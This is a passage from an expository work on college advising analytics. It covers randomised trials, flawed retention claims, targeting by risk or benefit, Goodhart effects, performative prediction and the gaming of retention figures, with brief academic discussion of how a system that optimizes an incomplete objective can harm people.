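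According to The Markup, the state's education department had asked for $20 million in grants for struggling districts. The governor cut the grants, and the department turned to the warning system instead. Because a few schools account for so many dropouts, the grants might well have done more than the warning system to reduce them.

### An advising trial at 11 universities

A large randomised trial of analytics-based advising found no overall effect on graduation. In the trial, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), 11 American public universities recruited students who had low incomes or were the first in their families to go to college. Half got their university's ordinary advising. The other half also got a dedicated adviser, usually with no more than 150 students, who helped them plan their degrees and contacted them when data suggested a problem.

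Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* reports results for 10,037 students after six years. The figures cover degrees and enrolment at any institution, so a student like Irene who transferred and graduated elsewhere would count as a success.

| Where | Outcome | Ordinary advising | MAAPS advising |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 universities | Graduated | 70% | 70% |
| All 11 universities | Graduated or still enrolled | 77% | 76% |
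| Georgia State | Graduated | 61% | 68% |
| Georgia State | Graduated or still enrolled | 72% | 77% |
| UC Riverside | Graduated | 78% | 77% |
| UC Riverside | Graduated or still enrolled | 85% | 80% |

The trial was large enough that an average gain of 3 percentage points in the graduation rate would probably have shown up. The comparison includes students who never met their MAAPS adviser, so it measures the effect of offering the advising, which is what a college needs to know before paying for it.

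Quoting Georgia State's 7-point gain in graduation without the overall result would be misleading. The evaluators examined two outcomes at 11 universities and called a result significant if its p-value was below 0.10, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise less than 10% of the time if the advising had no effect. With 22 results, you would expect about two to pass that test by luck. The two that passed were Georgia State's rise in graduation and Riverside's fall in persistence.

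Georgia State's result is the more convincing of the two. Its p-value was 0.018, and there were reasons to expect a larger effect there. Georgia State led the project and gave its students the extra advising for six years, while the other ten universities stopped after three. (According to one passage in the report, Georgia State stopped in spring 2020, which would make it four years.) The MAAPS adviser was also the student's only adviser at Georgia State. Eight other universities kept each student's departmental adviser as the main one, whom many students preferred to see. At four universities, between a third and a half of the students hadn't met their MAAPS adviser in person after two years. Some universities lacked a working alert system at first, six lost staff, and the pandemic disrupted the later years everywhere.

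These are sensible explanations, but the trial can't show which matter. Georgia State differed from the others in several ways at once, so a college that copied only the six years of advising might see no benefit. Within Georgia State, almost all the gain was among Black students, whose graduation rate was 55% with ordinary advising and 70% with MAAPS. For other students, the rates were 68% and 69%. Ithaka S+R points out that Black students received more help, an average of 47 interventions over four years compared with 42, but that difference seems too small to explain much of their larger gain.

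At Riverside, persistence was lower with MAAPS mainly because fewer students were still enrolled without a degree in the sixth spring (20, compared with 38 who had ordinary advising). The evaluators couldn't explain the difference. Some of the students who weren't enrolled may have been taking a break, and graduation rates hardly differed, so this is weak evidence of harm.

Students with MAAPS advisers rated their satisfaction with advising at 4.1 on average, compared with 3.7 for other students. Only about 8% of students answered that survey, though focus groups had similar results. Feeling supported may be good in itself, but a university that judged the project by satisfaction would have wrongly expected it to increase the number of degrees earned.

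The trial tested extra advisers, degree planning and alerts together, so it can't show what the predictions added. Harrow Creek could test the predictions separately by showing its advisers the risk scores of a random half of students while offering every student the same help. It would struggle to do this alone, because it would need about 1,250 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in retention from 70% to 75%.

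### Course Signals and the chocolates

Purdue University's Course Signals shows why a trial is worth running. The software gave each student in a course a green, yellow or red light based on marks, background and effort. Lecturers could follow up with messages or a referral. In a 2012 article for EDUCAUSE Review, Pistilli, Arnold and Bethune reported that 69% of students who had never taken a Signals course were still at Purdue after four years, compared with 87% of those who had taken at least one and 93% of those who had taken two or more.

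Mike Caulfield, who worked on online learning at another university, suspected that Purdue had reversed cause and effect. Students who leave early have fewer chances to take a Signals course. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, the software has no effect, and each student has a 50% chance of taking a Signals course each term. After the first term, 200 students leave, and 90% of those who finish the year return for a second year.

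| Signals courses taken | Started | Finished first year | Returned | Returned, out of those who started | Returned, out of those who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 200 | 180 | 60% | 90% |
| One | 500 | 400 | 360 | 72% | 90% |
| Two | 200 | 200 | 180 | 90% | 90% |

Software with no effect appears to raise retention from 60% to 90%. The last column corrects for this by comparing only students who had the same amount of time to take the courses. e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless* quotes Caulfield's analogy with car accidents, in which people who have had more accidents live longer on average because each extra year of life is another chance to have one.

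Alfred Essa, who worked on analytics at the publisher McGraw-Hill Education, ran a fuller simulation in which students received chocolates instead of taking Signals courses. The chocolates appeared to raise retention in much the same pattern as Purdue had found. *Student retention software comes under microscope* (Straumsheim, 2013) reports that Pistilli defended the work as a straightforward analysis of retention rates but agreed that it needed more research.

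The early and later results also differed. In the programme's first years, students who had taken one Signals course stayed at much higher rates than those who had taken none. This advantage nearly disappeared as Signals spread and even students who left early had often taken one. Caulfield noted in *Course Signals and Analytics* (2012) that, among students who entered in 2009, those with at least one Signals course returned for a second year at a rate only 1.3% higher than the others. If the software had caused the original gains, they should have survived its expansion.

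Course Signals may still have affected retention. Caulfield, in *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2013), expected the true effect to be positive but well below the 21% Purdue had advertised. He thought the difference mattered because colleges could spend the money on coaching or student aid instead. Other companies had also modelled their products on Purdue's.

Purdue's figures for grades within a course don't have this flaw. In statistics, the share of students who got a D or an F was 14% with Signals and 31% in an earlier term with the same professor. In psychology it was 14% and 19%. But the students were different, and they weren't randomly assigned. Caulfield also suggests that students may have done better in Signals courses by neglecting others, as his daughter did when she put off studying for other subjects because her maths teacher was so strict about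 homework. A college could check for this by comparing grades across all of a student's courses.

### A planning tool that lowered grades

Advice can also have a clear effect that is hard to judge. Researchers at Stanford built Carta, a website that shows students each course's past grades, weekly workload and reviews. Chaturapruek, Dee and colleagues (2018), in *How a data-driven course planning tool affects college students' GPA*, tested it on 6,516 undergraduates at a selective private university. They thought it impractical and unethical to require or forbid its use, so they encouraged a randomly chosen half of the students to use it, with an email and a prominent link. About 80% of the encouraged students used it that term, compared with 52% of the others.

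Encouragement lowered students' average grades that term by 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that using Carta lowered them by 0.28, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 39th percentile. The 0.05 figure is more secure because it depends only on the random assignment. The 0.28 figure applies to students who used Carta because of the encouragement, and depends on the assumption that the email and link affected grades only by getting people to use the site. Grades fell more among first- and second-year students, and among those with below-average grades.

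The researchers found no change in the difficulty, workload or variety of the courses students chose with Carta, so students seem to have done worse within the same courses.

A second experiment, with 5,989 students, varied what Carta displayed by default. Showing past grades lowered students' own grades by 0.05 standard deviations. Showing workload alone raised them by 0.06, but the gain disappeared when past grades were visible too. Perhaps students who saw that most people got an A decided they could work less, but the experiment didn't measure effort directly.

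Whether the lower grades are a loss depends on what students got in return. Chaturapruek and colleagues suggest that some may have traded slightly lower grades for less stress and more well-being, which could be worthwhile at a high-pressure university. A student who sleeps instead of polishing an essay for ten hours may be better off with an A−, but not one who wrongly concludes that a course is easy and learns less chemistry than she needs for medical school. The experiments measured neither learning nor well-being, so their results don't show which of these happened.

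The answer probably also varies between colleges. Almost everyone at the university in the study graduates, but at Harrow Creek the same drop in grades could put a student with an average just above 2.0 on academic probation. If Harrow Creek bought a similar tool, the college could show workload and hide past grades until it had tested both, and it should ask students about their stress and study hours as well as recording their grades.

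### Targeting by risk or by benefit

Warning systems usually send help to the people at greatest risk. This is efficient only if those people also benefit most. In the notation of potential outcomes, let Y(1) be what happens to someone with help and Y(0) what happens without it. For people with characteristics x, the two quantities are:

chance of a good outcome without help = E[Y(0) | X = x]

benefit from help = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

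An early warning system estimates a student's risk of a poor outcome without help, which a college can learn from old records of students who got none. To estimate how much help would change that risk, the college needs data on similar students with and without help, ideally from a randomised trial.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) compares the two approaches using a trial at community colleges in New York. Students have to renew their federal financial aid applications every year, and the colleges randomly chose some students to get extra texts and emails reminding them to renew by a priority deadline. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who renewed by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The paper then estimates how much of this gain the colleges would have kept if they had reminded only half of the students.

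| Half of students who get reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to renew on time without one | Under a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest benefit, as estimated by a flexible model | 68% |
| Those with the largest benefit, as estimated from their chance of renewing anyway | About 75% |

Choosing the students most at risk was worse than choosing at random. Many of them had left college or were unlikely to respond to a text, while students who already meant to apply sometimes needed only a prompt.

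The most successful rule in the table was also fairly simple. It assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of renewing by the same factor. If a reminder raises a 50% chance to 57%, it raises a 5% chance to only about 6.5% and a 95% chance to about 96%. The colleges should therefore have started with students whose chances were near 50%. The flexible model did less well because the benefit for each type of student is hard to estimate, even with thousands of people in a trial.

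This result concerns a weak intervention, text messages, which are cheap enough to send to everyone, and Athey and colleagues caution that the relation between risk and benefit may differ elsewhere. Evidence from other fields is similar, though. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examines five datasets and finds that choosing people by estimated benefit produced more total benefit than choosing them by risk, usually even when the researchers deliberately biased the estimates. The relation between risk and benefit varied across the datasets, so a college can't assume that New York's pattern applies to its own students. Liu and colleagues describe an unemployment programme in which the predicted length of a person's unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the programme helped.

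The choice of which students to contact matters more when it uses an adviser's time. Suppose Harrow Creek's advisers can call 100 students. A call lowers the risk of leaving from 60% to 58% for students in a high-risk group, and from 35% to 25% for students in a lower-risk group. Calling 100 lower-risk students would keep 10 more enrolled, compared with 2 more if the advisers called the high-risk group.

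Harrow Creek might still put the first group ahead. Liu and colleagues point out that there can be strong moral reasons to help those in greatest need, even when the total benefit is smaller. A college might think it owes more to students who arrived with the least money and the worst schooling. But it should know how much total benefit it would give up, and ask whether a call is the right help for these students. A student with a 60% risk of leaving may need a grant or child care, and a trial of phone calls can't show whether those would work.

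## How pursuing a proxy separates it from the good

Suppose a trial at Harrow Creek shows that advisers' calls keep more students enrolled, and a later survey shows that those students are glad they stayed. The college might then set its advisers a retention target. But both results come from a period when advisers had no target. Once they have one, they may call different students and tell them different things, and the college may change which students it counts.

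Goodhart's law covers several distinct processes, which Manheim and Garrabrant sort into four types:

- **Regressional:** choosing options by an imperfect measure also selects for the errors in that measure.
- **Extremal:** the measure reaches values at which its old relation to the good no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the organisation's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the good.
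- **Adversarial:** people with aims of their own respond to the measure.

The types often occur together, and some of the ways in which advising goes wrong don't fit neatly into any of them.

### Choosing the highest score

Harrow Creek wants to know which maths tutors to recommend. The good is how much a tutor improves students' work, and the proxy is the average rise in marks among the students each tutor happened to get. Some of those students would have improved anyway.

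proxy = good + error

Put both on a scale where the average tutor scores 0. Assume that the good and the error are independent, follow normal distributions, and each have a variance of 1. The expected good of a tutor who scores 3 is:

variance of good ÷ (variance of good + variance of error) × score = 1 ÷ (1 + 1) × 3 = 1.5

This is a regressional effect. The tutor is still a better choice than one who scores 2, but is probably only half as good as the score suggests. Next year the tutor's score will probably fall to about 1.5, even if the teaching stays the same.

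The proxy also becomes less informative among high scorers. Its correlation with the good is 0.71 across all tutors, but about 0.31 among the 1 in 60 who score above 3. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign, because stricter selection keeps raising the expected good even as the correlation falls towards zero.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest type to beat, using Bayes' rule. In this example, that means shrinking each score towards the average, with noisier scores shrunk more. The correction matters most when some scores are noisier than others. A tutor who scores 3 with three students and an error variance of 4 has an expected good of 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. Another who scores 2 with 48 students and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected good of 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, so Harrow Creek should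 recommend the second tutor.

Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. If a clerk enters one group's starting marks as 6 instead of 60, that group's tutor will go to the top of the list despite probably being average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the proxy and the good can even become negatively correlated among the highest scores. This happens when the errors have a thicker tail than the good and follow a power law, which makes extreme values much more common than a normal distribution does.

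Selection can also do harm without such extremes, if the largest errors favour the worst options. Suppose a recommender chooses courses by their average mark, which reflects both how much students learn and how generously the lecturer marks. For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for the expected good above a high cut-off is approximately:

(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c) × cut-off

Here a is the variance of learning, b is the variance of generosity, and c is the covariance between them. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25. Students in the courses with the highest marks then learn less than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that the good varies more than the error, which makes a + c positive. A college could check that assumption by having outsiders re-mark a sample of work from each course.

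### Moving effort to what counts

An adviser has ten hours a week to divide between keeping students enrolled (a hours) and helping them choose well (b hours). Suppose that:

good = √a + √b

proxy = √a

The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task achieves less than the one before.

| Hours on enrolment | Hours on choosing well | Proxy | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
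| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Going from an even split of the ten hours to spending all of them on enrolment raises the proxy by 41% and cuts the good by 29%. Moving only the first two hours cuts the good by 2%, and almost two-thirds of the total loss comes from moving the last hour. An adviser who started with only two hours on enrolment would raise both the proxy and the good by moving to five.

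This can happen without the adviser cheating. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, it is closest to the cobra effect, an adversarial effect named after a story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) work out how an employer should pay someone with several tasks when it can measure only some of them. They discuss paying teachers based on test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication.

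In one version of the model, people will do some work without a bonus, and an hour spent on one task is as tiring as an hour spent on another. If the employer rewards only the measured task, even a small bonus leads the worker to spend every hour on it. A worker on a fixed wage doesn't mind how the hours are divided and is willing to divide them as the employer wishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task.

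That proof doesn't strictly apply to Harrow Creek, because its advising would still be worth something without help in choosing well. But if a bonus for enrolment led the adviser to spend all their time on enrolment, they would have to work 20 hours instead of ten just to bring the good back to 4.47.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus for measured work rises when one task makes another easier. For example, an adviser who asks what a student wants from college may also learn about the unpaid bill that is about to force her out. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest grouping easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. Harrow Creek could pay a clerk for each payment plan arranged and keep its advisers on a fixed salary.

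Their evidence comes from firms selling electronic components, where the perceived difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. This fits the theory but is indirect evidence about advisers.

### Leaving something out of the objective

Software can neglect what its objective omits even without a financial incentive. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that serves a person who cares about several attributes of the world, but whose objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The system keeps increasing its score on that objective for as long as it can.

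They prove that the person will eventually end up worse off than any level you care to name, provided that two conditions hold:

- **Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.** Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, which means closed and bounded.
- **At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.** If it reaches a lower limit early, the loss may be modest.

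The first condition usually holds when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, as there is more of it. It is also necessary, because without it a system could pursue some incomplete objective indefinitely while the person's utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

The example of the adviser's ten hours is a small version of this model. The loss stops at 29% because an adviser can't spend fewer than zero hours helping students choose. It could be larger if the advice became worse than none, for example if an adviser hid the option of transferring. A college that uses a retention target should therefore ask how badly its advisers or software could treat a student while keeping her enrolled.

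Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. When the objective includes only the first two, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

The theorem applies to a system that pursues a fixed objective without limit, and it doesn't establish how soon the harm begins. Software that only ranks 200 names can do little to cause such a loss. The risk grows if the software also writes the messages, plans the timetable and decides who gets a grant.

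### Scores outside past experience

Suppose Harrow Creek's full-time students have always taken between 12 and 16 credits a term, and those who took more credits within that range graduated sooner and learned as much in each course. A recommender optimized for early graduation might extend the pattern and recommend 21 credits, a load no full-time student there has tried.

This could fail in two ways, and Manheim and Garrabrant class both as extremal. The model may be too simple. Each extra credit might always have made studying slightly harder, but the effect was too small to notice between 12 and 16 credits. Or conditions may change beyond some point. If the college charges extra tuition above 18 credits, students who go over the limit may take night shifts to pay for it.

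*Embedded Agency* argues that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger. More records of students taking 12 to 16 credits would help Harrow Creek estimate the noise in its data, but might reveal nothing about students taking 21. The college could cap recommendations at 16 credits, or let a few volunteers try 18 and follow them closely.

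### Changing the cause or the count

Once Harrow Creek sends reminders to log in to the course website, logins become a weaker sign of motivation, because the reminders cause some of them.

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests whose results are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, the correlation is likely to fall. The pupils aren't necessarily worse off, but further selection by either test may work less well. A teacher who simply changes the marks adds nothing to learning and makes the marks a worse measure of it.

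A college can also raise its retention rate by changing which students it admits. Suppose 600 of Harrow Creek's 1,000 entrants went to well-funded schools and have an 85% chance of returning, while the other 400 have a 60% chance. Overall retention is 75%. If the college instead admits 800 from the first group and 200 from the second, retention rises to 80%, although no student has become more likely to return. The 200 applicants it turned away don't appear in the figure. A college's choice of when to count students and what standard to set for passing can have similar effects.

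### Predictions that change what they predict

When an adviser calls a student because of her risk score, the score may affect whether she drops out. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that it is more than a restatement of Goodhart's law. A forecast can change an outcome even if nobody has made that outcome a target.

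Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 he argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one public forecast would still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

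But an accurate forecast isn't always the most helpful one. Take a group of Harrow Creek students who would have a 50% risk of leaving without help. Suppose that advisers do more for students with higher scores, so that:

actual risk = 0.50 − 0.4 × score

A model trained on records from before the advisers arrived gives these students a risk score of 0.50. The advisers work hard, and the actual risk falls to 0.30. After the vendor retrains the model, the score drops to 0.30, so the advisers do less and the risk rises to 0.38. With further retraining, the score and the actual risk both settle at about 0.36. The model is then accurate, but 36 in 100 of these students leave, compared with 30 when the advisers were working hard.

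Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable when the data collected while it is in use give no reason to change it. They compare stable points to echo chambers. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that predictions can always be made accurate, however they influence the data, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. Harrow Creek could avoid the problem by continuing to estimate what the risk would be without help, and not reducing the calls just because they had worked.

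Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival, so it stops treating those with fast-growing tumours, whose expected survival is shorter. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients lose the most from going untreated. They die sooner, and the model then appears to sort patients even better than before.

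The same could happen with tutoring. Suppose Harrow Creek used to tutor everyone in a hard course, but now has fewer tutors and reserves them for students who are likely to pass.

| Model's prediction | Pass rate when everyone had a tutor | Pass rate under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to pass | 85% | 85% |
| Unlikely to pass | 60% | 40% |

The gap between the groups has grown from 25 points to 45, so the model looks better, but 20 in every 100 students in the second group now fail because of the new rule. If the college had previously tutored nobody, a wider gap would have meant that the tutoring was helping the students likely to pass. You therefore can't tell from an increase in accuracy whether a tool has helped or harmed people unless you also know what the organisation did before.

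van Amsterdam and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about calibration, which means that about 30 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. In their model, if predictions are well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using them, the tool has changed nobody's outcome and was useless for deciding on treatment. Their proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, though their simulations found harmful self-fulfilling models under ordinary conditions too.

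Withholding help can also prevent an organisation from discovering its mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival chance below 10%. If the treatment later improves, nobody will find out that it could save these patients, because none of them receive it.

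Retraining doesn't always make feedback worse. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that if any part of an outcome, however small, doesn't depend on the model, retraining with a suitable penalty on large predictions will converge towards that part, even when the model's own influence is strong.

Suppose a recommender lists courses by predicted enrolment, and courses with higher predictions attract more students. If 100 students want a course anyway, and the listing adds half the predicted number, the prediction settles at 100 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 200. If the listing adds the same fraction of the prediction for every course, it inflates the figures but leaves the ranking unchanged. But if 150 students want another course and the listing adds only a tenth of the prediction, that course settles at 150 ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 167 and ranks below the first, even though more students wanted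 it. Hardt's analysis allows for such differences, but it concerns how well a model recovers the lasting part of its target. If the target is enrolment, even a perfect recovery doesn't show which course teaches students the most.

### When people adopt the measure as their own aim

An adviser may pursue student retention because the college pays for it, and after some years may come to believe that good advising means retention. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes this change in belief. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution presents a simplified version of them, often a number, and that version comes to dominate the person's decisions without being adapted to their circumstances.

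Nguyen's main example is the *US News and World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, students often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because some schools specialised in research, others in corporate work and others in serving poor communities. Once the rankings appeared, most students relied on them. Many schools gave up their distinctive missions, because they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the rankings.

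Nguyen attributes the schools' response to perverse incentives, since administrators could have kept their values and still felt forced to compete. He thinks value capture better explains the students' behavior, because most of them seemed to care about rank for its own sake. This claim is harder to establish, because employers also look at rankings, so a student who talks only about rank may have a practical reason.

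The distinction affects what a college can do about the problem. If an adviser is responding to a bonus, Harrow Creek can remove it, but that may change nothing if he has come to see Irene's transfer as a personal failure. He might still say that he cares about students' futures while judging each week by how many of them stayed. Nguyen calls this application capture, because people continue to profess a value but let a number determine how they apply it. A student like Bridget might also say that she wants to design boats, but choose Sports Marketing because it protects her average.

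Adopting a measure can be useful. Many people buy step counters for the motivation, and Nguyen doesn't argue that value capture is always wrong. He objects that institutions design their measures to be easy to count and compare across many people, so the measures often fit a particular person's life badly. People usually refine their values by noticing what leaves them interested or miserable, and they lose the benefit of that refinement if they adopt a number unchanged.

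A proxy under your own control is different because you can check it and drop it. You might aim for a daily step count for a few months, then abandon the target if you don't feel healthier. Advisers could make a similar check by reviewing a few cases each term without knowing whether the students stayed. Such reviews matter for correcting the proxy as well as for the adviser's own values, because a college relies partly on its staff to notice when the number is misleading.

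### When pursuing a proxy does no harm

A proxy is safest when the available ways of raising it also serve the good, as Georgia State's small grants to cover students' unpaid balances probably did. Harrow Creek could make a retention target safer by having outsiders mark its exams, keeping admissions decisions independent of the target, and counting a transfer that suits the student as a success.

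Choosing the option with the highest score is usually safe when the proxy's errors are modest, rarely extreme, and unrelated to the good, and when the options resemble those on which the college tested the proxy. Under these conditions, the best-scoring tutor may disappoint the college but is still likely to be better than one picked at random.

Protecting whatever the objective omits also helps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay constant and the objective correctly values the others, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Suppose Harrow Creek guarantees each adviser five hours a week for helping students choose well, and hires someone else to work on enrolment. Extra work on enrolment then can't reduce those five hours. But it is hard to know what else needs protection, since people often leave something out of an objective because they didn't think of it.

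Limiting how hard a system pursues its objective can also help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for a model of AI agents, that pursuing some imperfect objectives can make things better than they are now if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

Pursuing a proxy for something the organisation has neglected is also often safe. When the adviser spends two hours on enrolment and eight on helping students choose, an extra hour on enrolment adds about twice as much good as an extra hour on choosing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small gains in the proxy leave the person better off overall if the objective covers the attributes that matter most at the margin. They assume that the system gives up an omitted attribute only when doing so helps its objective. Without this assumption, the system could destroy something valuable for a tiny gain.

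The guarantee holds only while those attributes are the most valuable to improve. For the adviser, it ends at five hours on each task, because an extra hour is then worth the same on either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that improvement can continue if people keep revising the objective and the system changes the world slowly enough for them to do so. Harrow Creek could therefore set a retention target for a year when its advisers had neglected enrolment, and drop it once an hour spent helping students choose well would do more good.

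## Retention and course completion under pressure

A college can raise its retention or completion rate by helping more students succeed, but help is expensive and doesn't always work. In the MAAPS trial, extra advising did not change the overall graduation rate. Changing who counts as an entrant or what counts as a pass costs much less. Most well-documented cases involve people trying to improve a number without advising software. They still matter to anyone who buys such software, because the same pressure applies to a system that predicts or optimizes the same number.

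### Leaving before the count

In August 2015, Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland surveyed its new students during orientation. The survey's introduction called it "a very valuable tool that will help you discover more about yourself" and said there were no wrong answers. Lecturers heard that the president's office hoped to use the results to develop better admissions measures. On the evening before the survey, the president, Simon Newman, emailed the provost: "My short term goal is to have 20-25 people leave by the 25th." The university would count its entrants for federal reporting on 25 September, and Newman expected the departures to raise retention by 4–5%.

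The student newspaper, The Mountain Echo, published these emails in *Mount President's Attempt to Improve Retention Rate*. Colleagues who read them feared that the university would use the survey to choose which students should leave, and one dean called that unethical. The associate provost pointed out that the university could dismiss students only for missing classes or causing a disturbance. In September, Newman asked Greg Murry, who ran a first-year course, for a list of students whose lecturers doubted they would finish the year. Murry replied that they didn't know enough to judge and might remove students who would have succeeded. By Murry's account, Newman answered that there would be "some collateral damage". Three unnamed sources told the paper that the president's office had the reporting deadline extended to 2 October. Nobody supplied any names, and the plan failed.

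Newman denied ever aiming to "kick out" students for doing badly. According to Higher Ed Dive, he said the plan was meant to serve students better and help them succeed, possibly at a less selective institution. This defence has some force, since a student who is certain to fail loses less time, and perhaps less money, by leaving in September than in May. But Newman's email set a number of departures and justified it by the retention rate before anyone had asked the students what they wanted.

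The arithmetic explains the temptation. Suppose that 800 of a college's 1,000 entrants would return for a second year. The college urges 40 of them to leave before the count, including 10 who would have stayed:

retention = (800 − 10) ÷ (1,000 − 40) = 790 ÷ 960 = 82.3%

Retention has risen by 2.3 percentage points, and the college has ten fewer students. It could choose much less carefully and still gain.

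| Of the 40 urged to leave, number who would have stayed | Entrants counted | Students who return | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody urged to leave | 1,000 | 800 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 960 | 790 | 82.3% |
| 25 | 960 | 775 | 80.7% |
| 32 | 960 | 768 | 80.0% |

Urging students to leave raises a college's retention rate as long as those who go were less likely to return than the average entrant. Irene's risk score at Harrow Creek was 0.38, so about 62 in 100 students like her would return. If a college urged 40 such students to leave, it would lose about 25 who would have stayed, and its retention rate would still rise. The Mountain Echo describes a survey and a request for lecturers' opinions, with no predictive software. The lecturers could refuse to name anyone, whereas an early warning system produces a list of names every week.

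A college can remove this incentive by fixing its list of entrants on the first day of classes and calculating retention from that list. In the first example, the rate would then fall from 80% to 79%.

### Higher grades and more degrees

American college completion rates fell in the 1970s and 1980s and have risen since the 1990s. In *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?*, Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022) compared two national surveys, one of people due to finish high school in 1992 and one of people due to finish in 2004. Among those who went to college, the share who had a bachelor's degree within eight years of their expected high school graduation rose from 48.7% to 52.5%.

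The usual explanations don't fit. The later entrants had slightly lower maths scores, and other research found that students were studying less while tuition was rising. Based on changes in the students and colleges, completion should have fallen by 1.9 percentage points.

First-year grades, however, had risen from an average of 2.44 to 2.65 on a four-point scale. To estimate the effect of this rise, the researchers fitted a model that predicted graduation from grades, test scores, family background and type of college. They then gave each student in the later group the grades of the student at the same rank in the earlier group, changing nothing else. The predicted graduation rate fell by 3.57 percentage points, which is 95% of the actual rise in the graduation rate.

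The 95% figure doesn't mean that soft marking produced 95% of the extra graduates. In the same calculation, other changes lowered completion by 1.1 points, and a further rise of 1.3 points is unexplained. The figure also assumes that the link between grades and graduation is causal, but students with better grades graduate more often for many reasons, and Denning and colleagues warn against a causal reading of this step. The calculation also can't distinguish easier marking from better work.

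At a public liberal arts college, two compulsory science courses often reused the same final exam, which was marked by machine or by teams of staff. Among students with the same score on the same exam, course grades rose by about 0.06 points a year, which would add up to more than half a letter grade over ten years. The exam counted for only 20–26% of the course grade, so better coursework could explain part of the increase. Across all first-year courses at the college, grades rose by about 0.02 points a year after allowing for exam scores. At nine large public universities, grades also rose among students with the same admission test scores, home postcode and first-term courses.

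Higher grades could lead to more degrees because many universities dismiss students whose average falls below about 2.0, and 11% more students were above that cutoff in the later survey. Being above it may have helped some of them, since Ost, Pan and Webber found that students in Ohio just above such a cutoff later earned more than those just below it. Denning and colleagues accept that easier grading has an ambiguous overall effect on welfare, since employers wanted more graduates even if the average graduate knew less.

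It is harder to show that pressure to raise completion caused the change. Denning and colleagues consider it a likely candidate, because graduation rose mostly at public colleges, where states had tied more funding to graduation. But grades rose at every type of college except for-profit ones, and lecturers have their own reasons to mark generously, such as better evaluations from students. Studies also disagree on whether performance funding leads colleges to award more degrees.

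This research affects how a college should judge advising software, although none of it is about such software. A college that bought an early warning system while its grades were rising would probably have seen completion rise even if nobody had used it. A vendor's chart of completion before and after the purchase would make the whole increase look like the software's effect.

### Lenient passing and lenient grading

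*Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to high school students who get a lenient grader, which national trends can't show. It uses records from Los Angeles for 2004–2013 and Maryland for 2013–2023 to estimate how far each teacher's grades exceeded what students' test scores and earlier grades would predict, and how much more likely each teacher was to let a student pass.

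The two kinds of leniency had different effects. The table shows the estimated effect of one year with maths and English teachers who were one standard deviation more lenient in one way, with the other kind held constant.

| Outcome | More lenient grading overall | More lenient passing |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores the next year, Los Angeles | 0.02 standard deviations lower | No detectable change |
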